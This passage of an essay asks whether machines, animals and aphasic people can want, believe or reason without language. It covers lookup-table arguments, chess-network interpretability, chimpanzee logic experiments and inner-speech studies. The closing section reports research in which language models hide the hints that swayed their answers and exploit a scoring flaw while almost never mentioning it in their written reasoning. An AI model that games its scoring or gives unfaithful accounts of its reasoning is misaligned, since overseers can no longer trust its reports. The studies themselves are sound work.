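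Block doesn't require every thinker to work as people do. He says that if we met Martians who behaved like us and found that their minds worked very differently, it would be crude chauvinism to deny that they were intelligent. He rules out only one kind of process, an extremely simple search through an enormous memory, and admits that he can't say exactly what richer processing a thinker needs. His objection to a machine that searches this way doesn't depend on its having programmers, since he would call it just as unintelligent if its tapes had come into existence by a cosmic accident.

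This conclusion about intelligence doesn't automatically extend to wanting. Block thinks other arguments had already shown that behaviour alone can't define a desire. For example, someone who wants an ice cream will take the cone you hold out only if she knows it is ice cream and doesn't mind owing you a favour. But if being willing is a disposition to choose, the robot with the stored table is still willing to spend 80 units, even if it doesn't think.

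Dennett's definition is harder to accept for belief. The interpretation that best predicts the Aunt Bertha machine's replies would include the belief that it has a nephew. By Dennett's definition, the machine would then really believe this, but few people who knew how it worked would agree.

### How large the table would have to be

Suppose a machine faces 50 possible inputs at each step and has to cope with 20 steps. The number of complete histories is

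50²⁰ ≈ 9.5 × 10³³,

or about 10³⁴. The table also needs entries for the shorter histories, but they add only about 2 per cent. At a billion entries a second, writing the table would take about 3 × 10¹⁷ years, more than 20 million times the present age of the universe. Every further step multiplies the table by 50.

Block considers that if there are 10¹⁵ meaningful sentences of twenty words and an hour's conversation contains 100 of them, there are 10¹⁵⁰⁰ possible strings. He also describes a version of the machine that branches like a tree and stores a single reply to each thing the judge might type. Only the judge's 50 sentences then multiply the possibilities, so the number falls to about 10⁷⁵⁰. This is still far more than the number of particles in the universe.

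One might object that such a machine is impossible and so can't refute anything. Block replies that he is attacking a view about what intelligence is. If being intelligent just means being able to give sensible replies, then an unintelligent machine that could give them is a counterexample even if nobody could ever build it. He adds, though his argument doesn't need it, that physics doesn't rule out infinitely divisible matter, in which case the tapes might fit inside a head.

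Block reports that Dennett, commenting on an early version of the paper, proposed amending the definition of intelligence to the capacity to respond sensibly without letting search grow exponentially. Block replies that this concedes his point, because it sets a condition on a system's inner workings. He also finds the condition hard to state. If an intelligent system must avoid exponential growth altogether, people may fail, since their brains may only delay it long enough to be useful. If delaying it is enough, a table with clever memory-saving tricks might pass.

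*Behaviorism and psychologism*, a reply to Block, argues that we don't need to consider the processing at all, because the linguistic behaviour of Block's machine shows that it lacks intelligence. The machine can't discuss anything that happened after the programmers finished, and it has nothing to say once its hour is over. Block had considered both points and answered that a castaway without news can be intelligent, and that people can't talk forever either, because they die. A defender of the behavioural view could require sensible replies over an unlimited time, but nobody has ever observed that in a person.

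Both sides have a point, because they are answering different questions. Block's lookup-table machine need only be possible in principle to show that sensible behaviour doesn't entail working anything out. The size of the table matters when we ask what an actual machine is probably doing. If it copes with a vast range of situations that nobody prepared it for, it almost certainly isn't looking up its responses in a complete table.

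Dennett uses the same point in *True Believers*. He observes that making a system handle even ten per cent more inputs or words tends to increase its internal complexity by orders of magnitude. A brain is finite and quick, so it must represent things in some compact way that it can keep extending. His test for having beliefs is based only on behaviour, but in practice it severely limits what can be inside a versatile believer. It leaves open whether the compact method uses sentences, maps or something else.

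The inference also fails for small tasks. The robot with the stored table needs only 2,211 entries. Chess programmers have tabulated the outcome of every position with seven or fewer pieces, including the kings. With these tables, a program can win any winnable ending of that size without looking ahead.

### Beliefs "as if"

In 1980, the philosopher John Searle objected on different grounds to McCarthy's remark that even thermostats have beliefs. He distinguished systems that have intentional states from systems that only behave as if they had them. A gardener may say in a dry summer that the lawn is thirsty, but nobody thinks the lawn feels thirst. In Searle's view, the thermostat's belief is like the lawn's thirst. He argued that if we ignore the distinction, we will have to ascribe minds to everything, including water that "tries" to reach the bottom of a hill.

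This objection draws on an idea about where a machine's states get their content, which Dennett and Haugeland (1987) illustrate in *Intentionality* with an encyclopedia. The encyclopedia contains information about Paris only because people wrote it for other people to read. If engineers put the text into a computer that answers questions, the computer is still a tool for its users. If they build a computer that tries to beat them at chess, some of its states represent the position on the board, but one may still feel that they do so only because of what people made the computer for. Philosophers call content that depends on people's purposes in this way derived intentionality, and contrast it with the original intentionality of human thought. Dennett and Haugeland call this line of thought a persuasive theme that "is not really an argument", and list Searle and Fodor among those who believe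 in original intentionality.

Their clearest example is a drinks machine in the United States that accepts quarters. When someone inserts a quarter, the machine goes into a physical state that we might describe as detecting a quarter. Some worthless metal discs also put it into this state, which we count as an error because the owners want quarters. Now suppose the owners move the machine to Panama, where a quarter-balboa has the same weight, size and metal as a US quarter. The machine works exactly as before, but accepting a quarter-balboa is now correct and accepting a US quarter is a mistake. So the state's meaning seems to depend entirely on the owners.

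Dennett replies that such machines differ from people only in degree. A thermostat's state is about a particular boiler only because someone has connected it to that boiler. He thinks the same is true of your beliefs. Your belief that the boiler is on is about the boiler in your cellar, and not an exact duplicate on a distant planet, because you live with yours. But you have far more connections to your surroundings than a thermostat does, so almost any change in your surroundings would affect you. Increasingly complex devices lie between thermostats and people, and Dennett finds "no magic moment" at which real representation begins. He thinks that trying to draw a line would be an endless task unless someone simply stipulated where it goes.

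A difference can be real without a sharp boundary. Nobody can say how many hairs a man must lose to be bald, but some men are bald and others aren't. Searle could accept many borderline cases and still insist that thermostats clearly don't have beliefs. He would then have to explain what real believers have that thermostats lack. His answer was that brains have causal powers that running a program isn't enough to produce, but he couldn't say precisely what those powers were.

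Dennett's other reply repeats what he said about Nozick's Martians, that the patterns we describe with words like "want" are real. In his example, someone who overhears a woman on the telephone asking her husband to buy wine before he brings his boss home can predict that a car will arrive with two people and a bottle. A Martian would have to trace a huge number of physical interactions to predict the same thing, so the listener's success would look like magic to the Martian.

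This reply doesn't fully answer Searle's objection, because the Aunt Bertha machine would show the same kind of pattern. The judge could predict many of its replies by asking what such an aunt would want to say.

### Wants that drive

The biologist Daniel McShea also thinks that a system's inner workings matter, but he argues in *Machine wanting* (2013) that wants, preferences and cares are physical things or events, not ideas or propositions. On his view, pure logic can't produce a want, so a machine that did nothing but logic would never want anything. A robot could store the sentences "The battery is nearly empty" and "Robots with empty batteries stop" and correctly infer that it will soon stop, but these sentences alone would not make it go to its charging dock.

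On McShea's account, every goal-directed system consists of a smaller thing moving within a larger field that directs it. One example is a bacterium swimming towards food through a cloud of dissolved sugar. It is free enough to wander off course, but the field brings it back. This gives it the persistence that Soares also treated as the mark of wanting. In a person, the field would probably be a pattern of neural activity that contains the mechanism for producing behaviour.

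The argument rules out fewer machines than it seems to. A computer is a physical device, and its program can do more than draw conclusions. The calculating robot, for example, compares two numbers and switches its motors on or off according to the result. McShea allows that the larger field could be virtual, so ordinary computers might simulate behaviour driven by wants, although he suspects that a physical field works better and might require new hardware. Fodor could also agree that a sentence doesn't cause behaviour by itself, since on his theory the desire box gives it that effect.

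Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini mention a case from the philosopher Warren Quinn, who imagined being in a strange state that disposed him to turn on any radio he saw that was off. He doesn't do it to hear music or the news, and he sees nothing good in it. He can be said to want the radios on, but only in the thin sense that he is disposed to turn them on. The philosopher Chris Heathwood distinguishes this sense of "want" from being genuinely attracted to something. If the distinction is sound, correctly predicting what someone will pursue doesn't always show that it appeals to them.

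### Which theories admit machines

Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini examine theories of belief and desire roughly in order of how much each requires of a system's inner structure. They focus mainly on language agents like those in the simulated town of Smallville.

| Theory | What it requires | Machines with beliefs or desires |
|---|---|---|
| Narrow dispositionalism | being disposed to act, and to move into other inner states, in suitable ways | language agents; on Stalnaker's version, also simple programs that learn from rewards |
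| Interpretationism | behaviour that an interpreter can make sense of as rational | language agents; on many versions, also systems that use no language |
| Wide dispositionalism | being disposed to have conscious experiences as well | only borderline cases, unless machines can be conscious |
| Representationalism | inner states that have content and cause behaviour much as everyday psychology expects | language agents |
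| Psychofunctionalism | inner states that play the roles found in a scientific theory of human thought | perhaps not even language agents |

The second row includes Dennett and Davidson, but Davidson's further conditions would exclude the chess program and probably many language agents. Theories on which desiring something is being disposed to feel pleasure at the prospect of it belong with the third row. On such a theory, a machine without consciousness would have no desires. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini reject the consciousness requirement, partly because we could plausibly know that aliens had beliefs and desires before we knew whether they were conscious.

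Representationalism sets stricter conditions on a system's inner structure than the first three theories, but language agents easily meet them through the sentences they store. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini write, "Their language of thought is English!" A neural network that has taught itself to play chess is a harder case. It behaves as if it wanted to win, but nobody wrote goals or plans into it in a readable form, so researchers have to find out what the numbers inside it represent.

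### Look-ahead in a chess network

Leela Chess Zero is a chess engine that combines a neural network with a program that searches through possible moves. *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (Jenner, Kapur and colleagues, 2024) studies the network without the search program. The network takes in one position, passes it once through 15 layers of calculation and gives a probability for every legal move. Without search, it reached a rating of over 2600 on the website Lichess. It might play this well by recognising promising patterns in the current position, or it might have learned to look ahead during that single pass.

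Jenner and colleagues started with 900,000 puzzles, each with a single winning first move. They discarded those that a weaker network could solve, since pattern recognition might be enough for them, and those that Leela got wrong. This left about 22,500. In one of these, White moves a knight to g6, Black's only reply is to take it with a pawn, and White then checkmates by moving a rook to h4. Counting each player's turn as one move, the checkmate is the third move. If Leela looks ahead, it should have information about the rook's move to h4 while it is still choosing the knight move.

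This could be tested because the network keeps a separate set of numbers for each of the 64 squares. Jenner and colleagues made a small change to each position, such as adding or removing a piece, that greatly affected Leela's choice of move but hardly affected the weaker network's. They then ran Leela on the original position, but replaced the numbers for one square in one layer with those from the altered position. If this affected Leela's choice, the network was using information it held at that square.

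Substituting the numbers in the tenth layer at the square where the third move would land lowered the log odds of the correct first move by 1.88 on average, enough to reduce a probability of 50% to 13%. The largest effect in each puzzle from any of the 61 squares with no special role averaged only 0.55, enough to reduce 50% to about 37%.

They also found a component that often carries information from the square of the third move to the square of the first. When they set one number in this component to zero, out of about 1.5 million similar numbers in the network, the log odds fell by more than 1.5 in over a tenth of the puzzles. They then trained a simple probe on the network's activity, and it identified the best third move with 92% accuracy in positions where Leela found a single best line. The probe shows only that the information was present, but the other two tests show that the network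 used it.

Jenner and colleagues got these results on puzzles they selected as likely to require looking ahead, and they don't claim that Leela looks ahead in every position. In 83% of the puzzles, the opponent's reply landed on the same square as the first move, usually because the opponent was capturing a sacrificed piece. The effects were weaker in the other puzzles.

Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, followed up this work and found that the network can process information about positions up to seven moves ahead. Cruz also found evidence that the network considers several possible lines of play, and that how it looks ahead varies greatly from position to position.

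None of this involves English. The researchers found information about a future move in the numbers for the squares concerned, without assuming that Leela had anything like sentences. The network also contains reusable parts, which a supporter of the inner code might cite. Jenner and colleagues identified 22 components that link squares a knight's move apart and 29 that link squares a rook's move apart. But these parts follow the geometry of the board, and a map also has parts that one can use for many routes.

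### A mate found and not played

Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025) found in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* that Leela often doesn't play a forced mate it can see, though we would expect it to if it wants to win. They fed the network's half-finished calculations after each layer straight into the part that chooses a move, which shows roughly what the network would have played if it had stopped at that layer. In many puzzles, the correct move ranked first in a middle layer, but the final layers replaced it with another.

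They collected 8,648 of these "forgotten" puzzles, with otherwise the same criteria they used for the 23,601 that the network solved. They included a puzzle only if the network gave each of the player's later winning moves a probability above 50%, given the moves before it. About 46% of the forgotten puzzles ended in checkmate. Most involved a sacrifice, and in 68% of cases the network chose a quiet move instead. Leela has a second output that estimates the chance of winning, and in 97% of the puzzles this estimate was higher after the correct move than after the move the network chose.

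When Sandmann and colleagues repeated the earlier tests on the forgotten puzzles, they found much the same signs of look-ahead, though the effects were somewhat smaller. This suggests that the middle layers' success was not just luck. The researchers also found that the late layers increasingly favoured safe play over attack. When they adjusted the network's activity to counter this preference, the network played the correct move in 71.7% of the forgotten puzzles.

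Leela's network had found these mates and then preferred something safer, but nobody could have learned this from the moves alone. An opponent who escaped one would probably say that Leela hadn't seen it, which is a sensible ascription and fits the move but gets the cause wrong. McCarthy's distinction between "can't" and "won't" applies here because the two explanations call for different repairs. If Leela had missed the mate, it would need to look further ahead. Since it found the mate, a programmer would do better to weaken its preference for safety.

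### Sokoban and a theorem about general agents

In 2025, Thomas Bush and colleagues reported that a network had learned to plan in Sokoban, a puzzle game in which the player pushes boxes onto marked squares on a grid. The player can't pull boxes, so one careless push into a corner can make the puzzle impossible to solve. The network had learned the game by trial and error, without a built-in search routine. Bush and colleagues trained probes on the network's internal activity to predict, for each square, the direction from which the player would later step onto it and the direction in which the player would push a box off it. They could often read a route from the network before the player followed it, and changing the corresponding activity could send the player along a different route. Sandmann and colleagues cite this work as further evidence that a network's learned procedure can influence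 what it does.

In 2025, Jonathan Richens and colleagues took a more general approach and proved that any agent able to achieve a wide enough range of goals must contain a predictive model of its surroundings. The proof assumes that the surroundings have a finite number of states and fixed rules, that what happens next depends only on the present state and the agent's action, and that the agent can see the whole state and get from any state to any other. The agent must also accept goals that take many steps and achieve them with a success rate not too far below the best possible.

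A simplified example shows how one can recover the model. Suppose a gate opens on 70% of pushes, and a robot will push it ten times. We ask the robot to bet on whether the gate will open at most *k* times or more often. If the robot is good at such tasks, it picks the more likely outcome. The chance of at most six openings is about 35%, so at *k* = 6 it bets on more. The chance of at most seven is about 62%, so at *k* = 7 it switches. We can infer from the switch that the robot's choices reflect a probability of about 0.7. If the gate opened on 40% of pushes, the robot would switch at *k* = 4. More pushes give a finer estimate, and by asking about every action in every state we could reconstruct the rules of the robot's world. The theorem doesn't cover agents that pursue only goals they can reach in a single step.

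The method uses only the agent's choices, so it would also work on an enormous table that listed the right choice for every goal and situation. The table would contain a model of the world in the theorem's sense, even though it would choose without working anything out. The theorem therefore shows what information a versatile agent must contain in some form, but not whether the agent looks ahead.

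Someone who loses a rook ending to a computer can truly say that it wanted to win. The computer may have searched through the possible moves, looked ahead in a single pass as Leela's network sometimes does, or read the result from a stored table of endings. None of these methods requires it to form a sentence about winning. The player would have to examine the program, or test the network as Jenner and colleagues did, to find out which method it used.

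## Whether reasoning can go on without words

Psychologists look for reasoning without words by setting tasks that are hard to get right without working something out. They have given such tasks to animals, to people who have lost most of their language, and to people who say they rarely talk to themselves. They use these tasks because nobody can yet test a dog's brain for look-ahead the way researchers tested Leela's network.

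### Food under cups

*Do chimpanzees reason logically?* (Engelmann, Haux and colleagues, 2023) retells a story by the Stoic logician Chrysippus about a dog chasing a rabbit. The dog reaches a fork with three paths. It sniffs the first two, finds no scent, and runs down the third without sniffing. The dog may have reasoned that the rabbit took one of the three paths and didn't take the first or the second, so it must have taken the third. Chrysippus eventually decided that the dog was doing something simpler.

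Josep Call turned the story into an experiment in 2004. The experimenter hides food under one of two cups and then shows the animal that one cup is empty. An animal that picks the other cup may have reasoned "A or B, not A, therefore B", which logicians call a disjunctive syllogism. According to *Logical reasoning by a Grey parrot* (2019), infants as young as 17 months can pass this test, and so can some individuals of almost every species tested. When Engelmann and colleagues ran a version of it at a sanctuary in Uganda, 16 chimpanzees chose correctly 95% of the time.

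The simplest rival explanation is that the animal avoids a cup it has seen to be empty. Call tested this by hiding food under one of a pair of cups, leaving a third cup untouched, and then removing one of the pair (Jones and Call, 2025, *Contrasting two versions of the 4-cup 2-item disjunctive syllogism task*). The apes preferred the remaining cup of the pair to the untouched cup if the removed cup was empty, but had no preference if it had held the food. An ape that only avoided empty cups would have had no preference in either case.

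Two other explanations are harder to rule out. The animal may treat each cup as a "maybe" without connecting them. Or, as the psychologists Brian Leahy and Susan Carey suggested, it may guess where the food is, treat the guess as a fact, and guess again if it is wrong. Tests with more cups can help distinguish these explanations. With three cups, one piece of food is certainly under the first and another is under one of the other two. With four, the cups are in two pairs, and there is a piece of food under one cup in each pair.

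| What the animal sees | Choice counted | Logical reasoning | Separate "maybes" | One guess per pair | Chimpanzees |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two cups, one empty | the other cup | 100% | 100% | 100% | 95% |
| Three cups, one certain to hold food | the certain cup | 100% | 33% | 50% | 51% |
| Four cups, one empty | its partner | 100% | 33% | 50% | 48% |
| Four cups, food removed from one | either cup in the other pair | 100% | 67% | nearly 100% | 85% |

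Fourteen chimpanzees took the three-cup test and 13 took the four-cup tests. To control for the habit of picking whichever cup is next to the empty one, Engelmann and colleagues hid two pieces of food among four cups that formed a single group, so an empty cup gave no information about its neighbour in particular. In this control, the chimpanzees chose the cup in the same position 29% of the time, compared with 48% when the cups were in pairs. So they used the pairing, but much less reliably than the logic allows. Eight chimpanzees did no better in an easier version in which the cups were closer together and the empty one stayed open.

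Engelmann and colleagues conclude that their results fit non-deductive explanations best. Besides guessing, they consider the possibility that chimpanzees update probabilities. When one cup of a pair turns out to be empty, the chance that its partner holds food rises from a half to one, while the other two cups stay at a half each. They object that this doesn't predict a success rate of about 50%. But it does if a chimpanzee spreads its choices in proportion to the chances, as animals often do in other experiments:

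1 ÷ (1 + ½ + ½) = 50%.

The same rule predicts 50% with three cups and 100% when the experimenter removes food from one of four. The guessing account makes the same predictions, so the percentages can't show whether a chimpanzee has ruled something out or only replaced one guess with another.

Jones and Call also describe an earlier experiment, which they reported in *Chimpanzees (Pan troglodytes) recognize that their guesses could be wrong*. A chimpanzee chose one of two cups but couldn't look inside it. The experimenter showed it what was in the other cup, threw that away, and offered it a choice between its own cup and a half-sized piece of food in plain view. The chimpanzees settled for the half-sized piece more often when the discarded cup had held the food. They must have treated the contents of one cup as evidence about the other, because they had never seen their own cup empty and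 so can't just have been avoiding an empty cup.

### Baboons, and an orangutan that did well

Stephen Ferrigno and colleagues let monkeys do the searching themselves in *Reasoning Through the Disjunctive Syllogism in Monkeys* (2021). Four of nine olive baboons passed the preliminary tests. Each baboon opened one of four cups, arranged in two pairs, and then chose from the other three. If the first cup was empty, three of the four baboons opened the other cup in that pair more often than chance. If it held food, they chose at random, when they should have moved to the other pair.

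A commentary, *Do Monkeys and Young Children Understand Exclusive “Or” Relations?*, reports the same pattern in children aged two and a half to four. They inferred that B was true when A was false, but not that B was false when A was true. The second inference would be invalid if "A or B" allowed both to be true, but in this task only one cup in each pair held food. Five-year-olds made both inferences.

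The baboons may also have tended to search next to where they had just looked. Jones and Call calculate that an animal that picks a cup at random from a row of four, and then a neighbouring one, will stay within the same pair 75% of the time. This habit would help after an empty cup and hurt after a full one. It can't be the whole explanation, because the baboons' next choice depended on what was in the first cup.

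Jones and Call gave the four-cup task to 19 great apes of four species at an English zoo. As a group, the apes changed pairs in 60% of trials after an empty cup and 69% after a full one, a very small difference. One five-year-old orangutan did far better. When she searched for herself, she changed pairs in 8% of trials after an empty cup and 90% after finding food.

She could have done this by following the rule "move after a win, stay after a loss" without thinking about where the second piece was. So in a second experiment, with 15 apes, Jones and Call sometimes put both pieces under the same pair, so that an ape that had found one should stay with that pair. The orangutan always started with the right pair but sometimes left it after finding food, as the rule predicts. The apes from the first experiment also no longer did better than chance on the ordinary trials. Jones and Call found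 no evidence that the apes could apply the inference flexibly, although they allow that mixing the two kinds of trial may have made the task too hard.

These experiments give fairly good evidence that apes without language can use what they see in one place to work out what is in another. They give much weaker evidence that apes use anything like the words "or" and "not". An animal that fails at logic may still be reasoning, because weighing chances is also a way of deliberating.

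### Changing one's mind about a box

In *Chimpanzees rationally revise their beliefs*, Schleihauf, Sanford and colleagues (2025) studied a different kind of reasoning, also at a sanctuary in Uganda. Utrecht University's *Not only humans, but chimpanzees too are rational* describes the basic procedure. One of two boxes contained food. A chimpanzee received a clue about one box, made a choice, received a clue about the other box, and chose again. Hearing something move when the experimenter shook the box was a weak clue, and seeing inside the box was a strong one.

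Chimpanzees tended to change their choice when a strong clue followed a weak one, and to keep it when the weak clue came second. *Rational Belief Revision in Chimpanzees* (2026), a conference talk about experiments with this design, reports a sample of 15. Because the animals received the same clues in both orders, neither a habit of following the latest clue nor a habit of sticking with the first choice can explain the result. But the chimpanzees could have succeeded just by ranking sights above sounds.

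Two further experiments make that explanation less likely. In one, according to 404 Media, the experimenter gave a weak clue, then either repeated it by shaking the box again or gave a new one by dropping another piece of food into the box. The chimpanzees changed their minds more often when the second clue added information.

The other experiment tested what philosophers call an undermining defeater, which is information that removes the support for a belief without supporting an alternative. *Rational Belief Revision in Chimpanzees* describes two versions, with 22 chimpanzees. In one, a chimpanzee saw food through blurry glass and chose that box. The experimenter then revealed either a screen with a picture of an apple glued to it or a clear screen. In the other, the chimpanzee chose a box because it rattled, and the experimenter then revealed either a stone or a leaf. The chimpanzees were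 more likely to switch to the other box after seeing the picture or the stone than after seeing the clear screen or the leaf, so they weren't just reacting to something new or inedible.

A creature could behave in this way by keeping track of probabilities. Suppose that each box is equally likely to hold the food, and that one box in five also contains a stone. Either object makes a noise. The chance of hearing a rattle from the first box is then

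0.5 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.6,

so a rattle raises the chance that food is there to 0.5 ÷ 0.6, or about 83%. If the experimenter takes out a stone, the chance falls back to 50%, since the stone would have rattled anyway. If she takes out a leaf, which makes no noise, the chance stays at 83%. This calculation accounts for the switching, but nothing in it represents the thought "My reason was a bad one."

Schleihauf and colleagues claim more than this, writing that chimpanzees "metacognitively evaluate conflicting pieces of evidence", meaning that the animals think about their own grounds for belief. Scientific American's *Chimps Can Weigh Evidence and Update Their Beliefs Like Humans Do* contrasts such reflection with an amoeba's sensible but unreflective response to chemical traces of food. The chimpanzees are clearly well beyond the amoeba, but I think the experiments don't settle whether the chimpanzees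 reflect on evidence or only weigh it. Davidson, who thought that grasping an error takes language, could accept every result and still deny that the chimpanzee knew it had been wrong, though he would find it harder to deny that it had worked something out.

In a fourth experiment described in the talk, a chimpanzee could see whether a rival who chose the other box had looked at any evidence first. The chimpanzees changed their choice more often when only the rival had evidence than when only they did. The result was only just statistically significant (p = .043).

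### Arithmetic after a stroke

Chimpanzees can't show whether harder reasoning, such as long division, needs words, because they can't do it. People with severe aphasia, a loss of language caused by brain damage, provide a better test. In *Agrammatic but numerate* (2005), Rosemary Varley and colleagues studied three men with extensive damage to the left side of the brain. The men had great difficulty with grammar, and could not reliably tell from a sentence whether a man had killed a lion or the lion had killed the man. But they could tell which number to subtract from which, and they could solve problems with brackets. In 5 × (6 + 2), for example, the addition has to be done first, even though it is written second.

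In 2000, Varley and Michael Siegal described a man with similarly severe aphasia who did well on tests of causal reasoning and understood that another person could have a false belief. Understanding this requires "the concept of belief" in Roskies's strong sense, which is the sense most likely to need language.

The men in the arithmetic study had trouble understanding sentences as well as producing them, so it is hard to believe that they had lost only the ability to speak and could still talk to themselves. But they still knew some words, so their case is better evidence that reasoning can go on without grammar than that it can go on without any words.

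Evelina Fedorenko, Steven Piantadosi and Edward Gibson reviewed such cases, along with evidence from brain scans, in *Language is primarily a tool for communication rather than thought* (*Nature*, 2024). Certain areas of the brain respond strongly when a person reads or hears sentences, but hardly at all when the same person does arithmetic, solves logic problems or plans. They also pointed out that some people speak fluently despite serious intellectual disabilities, so language isn't enough for reasoning either.

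Other patients lose skill in both language and calculation. *Numerical Cognition in Neurodegenerative Disorders* reports a comparison of 14 people with a form of dementia that begins with language problems and 28 healthy people. The patients could still recognise numbers and compare their sizes fairly well, but their calculation was much worse. Their overall number skills were still worse than those of the healthy people after the researchers allowed for language ability, so language loss may not be the cause. *Beyond language* connects the difficulty with the parietal lobes, which process numbers and are often damaged by this disease.

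Some calculations may depend on words more than others. *Aphasia and herpes virus encephalitis* describes a man who did worse at multiplication than subtraction, and cites research suggesting that people multiply mainly by silent rehearsal and subtract mainly by picturing quantities. This would make sense for anyone who learned the times tables by reciting them. But he is only one patient, and he could no longer recognise the multiplication sign.

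These adults all learned arithmetic before they became ill, presumably with a lot of help from language. Their cases show that an adult can go on calculating without grammar, but not that a child could learn to calculate without it. In 2011, Elizabet Spaepen and colleagues described four deaf adults in Nicaragua who had never learned a conventional language and communicated with gestures they had developed at home. They handled money and had jobs, but they didn't reliably match the number of objects in a group when there were more than three, though hearing Nicaraguans without schooling could. So people may need a list of counting words or signs to learn exact numbers.

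### How often people talk to themselves

Someone who reasons in words all day may find it hard to believe that others don't. The psychologist Russell Hurlburt has studied people's inner experience by giving them a beeper that goes off at random. They note what they were experiencing just before the beep, and an interviewer later asks them about it in detail. In a 2008 study, Christopher Heavey and Hurlburt collected ten such moments from each of 30 students. Only about a quarter of the moments included inner speech, and some students used it far more often than others.

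About as often, students reported what Hurlburt calls unsymbolized thinking, which is thinking something definite without any words or images that they could detect. For instance, a woman might be wondering whether her friend will come by car or by bus, and be sure that this was the question although she hadn't put it into words.

These are reports from memory, and a person might miss faint inner speech or mistake its gist for a wordless thought. The reports don't count against Fodor's inner code, since nobody would expect to notice it. But anyone who claims that all conscious thinking consists of silent sentences has to argue that much of what people say about their own experience is mistaken.

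In *Not Everybody Has an Inner Voice* (2024), Johanne Nedergaard and Gary Lupyan compared 46 adults who reported little inner speech with 47 who reported a lot, to test whether the difference affects what people can do. The first group was worse at remembering lists of words and at judging whether the names of two pictured objects rhymed. Both tasks require keeping the sounds of words in mind.

The groups with more and less inner speech did equally well at switching between tasks, although earlier research had suggested that people do this by silently instructing themselves. Some participants with little inner speech may have used another method, such as tapping a different finger for each task. The groups also didn't differ in how categories affected their judgements of what they saw.

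The simplest rival explanation for the memory result is that people with poor memory for sounds notice less inner speech, and that silent speech itself doesn't help memory. The study can't exclude this, because Nedergaard and Lupyan did not assign anyone to have less inner speech. Either way, the weaknesses they found were in handling words, and nobody would say that the 46 people who reported less inner speech want, believe or deliberate less than the others.

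### What language may add

The Soviet psychologist Lev Vygotsky gave the best-known account of how talking to others could turn into thinking. In *Thought and Language* (1934), he argued that young children first use speech socially, then talk to themselves aloud, and eventually silently. He observed that children talked to themselves almost twice as much when a task went wrong. A child who found the blue pencil missing might say aloud that he would use the red one and wet it to make it darker. The words seem to be part of how he solves the problem.

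The child may have already found the solution and only been announcing it. But children talk to themselves more when they are stuck, which would be odd if the talk were just a by-product of thinking. Vygotsky did not say that all thinking develops in this way. He held that thought and speech have separate origins and accepted that chimpanzees solve practical problems without speech.

In 2002, the philosopher Peter Carruthers proposed that the mind contains specialised systems for subjects such as space, objects and people, and that sentences let a person combine what these systems produce. He relied on experiments in which Linda Hermer-Vazquez, Elizabeth Spelke and Alla Katsnelson hid an object in a corner of a rectangular room with one blue wall, turned people around until they lost their bearings, and asked them to find the object. The shape of the room narrows the search to two opposite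 corners, and the blue wall shows which is right.

Adults normally manage this. But when they had to repeat recorded speech while they searched, they often went to the wrong one of the two corners, as young children do. They did much better when they had to clap a rhythm instead, which suggests that the speech task did more than distract them. Carruthers thinks it prevented them from forming a phrase like "left of the blue wall".

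But fish can combine the two kinds of information. In 2002, Valeria Sovrano and colleagues trained small freshwater fish to find the way out of a rectangular tank with one blue wall, and the fish learned to use both the tank's shape and the wall's colour. So not every creature needs language to combine them. Human adults may have come to rely on words for something other animals do by other means, or repeating speech may take more attention than clapping.

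The case that reasoning needs language is stronger when a thought is about words or numbers, or when a person has to keep several premises in mind. Frankish's second kind of belief, a commitment to use something as a premise in conscious reasoning, would be hard to have without sentences. A chimpanzee can prefer the box it saw inside, but it can't write down its reason and check it for flaws later.

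### Language models that write out their reasoning

Many language models write a great deal of text before they answer. Developers found that prompting a model to write intermediate steps, known as a chain of thought, improved its answers to reasoning problems, and they later trained models to do this routinely. Each word a model writes becomes part of the input for the next, so the text can affect the answer.

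Chalmers compares this to a person thinking out loud, which often gives some insight into how the person reasons. Some systems generate intermediate steps that never appear in their output, and these remind him of inner speech. The text is also convenient for anyone who wants to know a system's beliefs and goals, because it is in sentences people can already read.

He nonetheless thinks it has serious limitations as evidence of attitudes. The main one is that the text is often unfaithful, meaning it gives an inaccurate picture of the processes that produced the answer. He cites a 2023 study by Miles Turpin and colleagues, who gave models multiple-choice examples in which the correct answer was always the first option. The models tended to choose the first option in new questions, but they almost never mentioned the pattern in their written explanations.

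In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic tested whether models trained to reason mention what changed their answers. They asked the same questions with and without a hint, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favours a certain answer. When a hint changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged it in its written reasoning only 25% of the time, and DeepSeek R1 did so 39% of the time.

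They also trained a model on tasks it could pass by exploiting a flaw in the scoring. It learned to do so in over 99% of cases, but in most of the tasks it mentioned the flaw less than 2% of the time.

A model can use a hint of this kind in a single step, so it has no need to write anything down. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, repeated the experiment later in 2025 with hints that took a lot of working out. The models then almost always showed the work. This suggests that the text is a better guide when a model needs it to reach the answer than when the answer is easy. (All these figures are for models that newer ones have since replaced, and the rates may have changed.)

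People also leave out what influenced them. In 1977, Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson reported asking shoppers to choose the best of four identical pairs of stockings. The shoppers strongly favoured the pair on the far right. When asked for their reasons, none mentioned its position, and nearly all denied that position could have had any effect.

Chalmers's second reservation is that written reasoning is probably very incomplete and omits important attitudes. A model may write twenty lines about a tax question without stating that it is trying to give the answer its user wants, even if that goal affects every line. The text can therefore leave out a goal the system is consistently disposed to pursue, and it can also include sentences that match nothing the system believes.

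His third reservation is about systems that don't normally write out their reasoning. Such a system can explain an answer when asked, but the explanation comes after the answer and plays no part in producing it. Leela's network would be like this if someone attached a program that described its moves in English. The description might be right, but someone would have to check it against the network.
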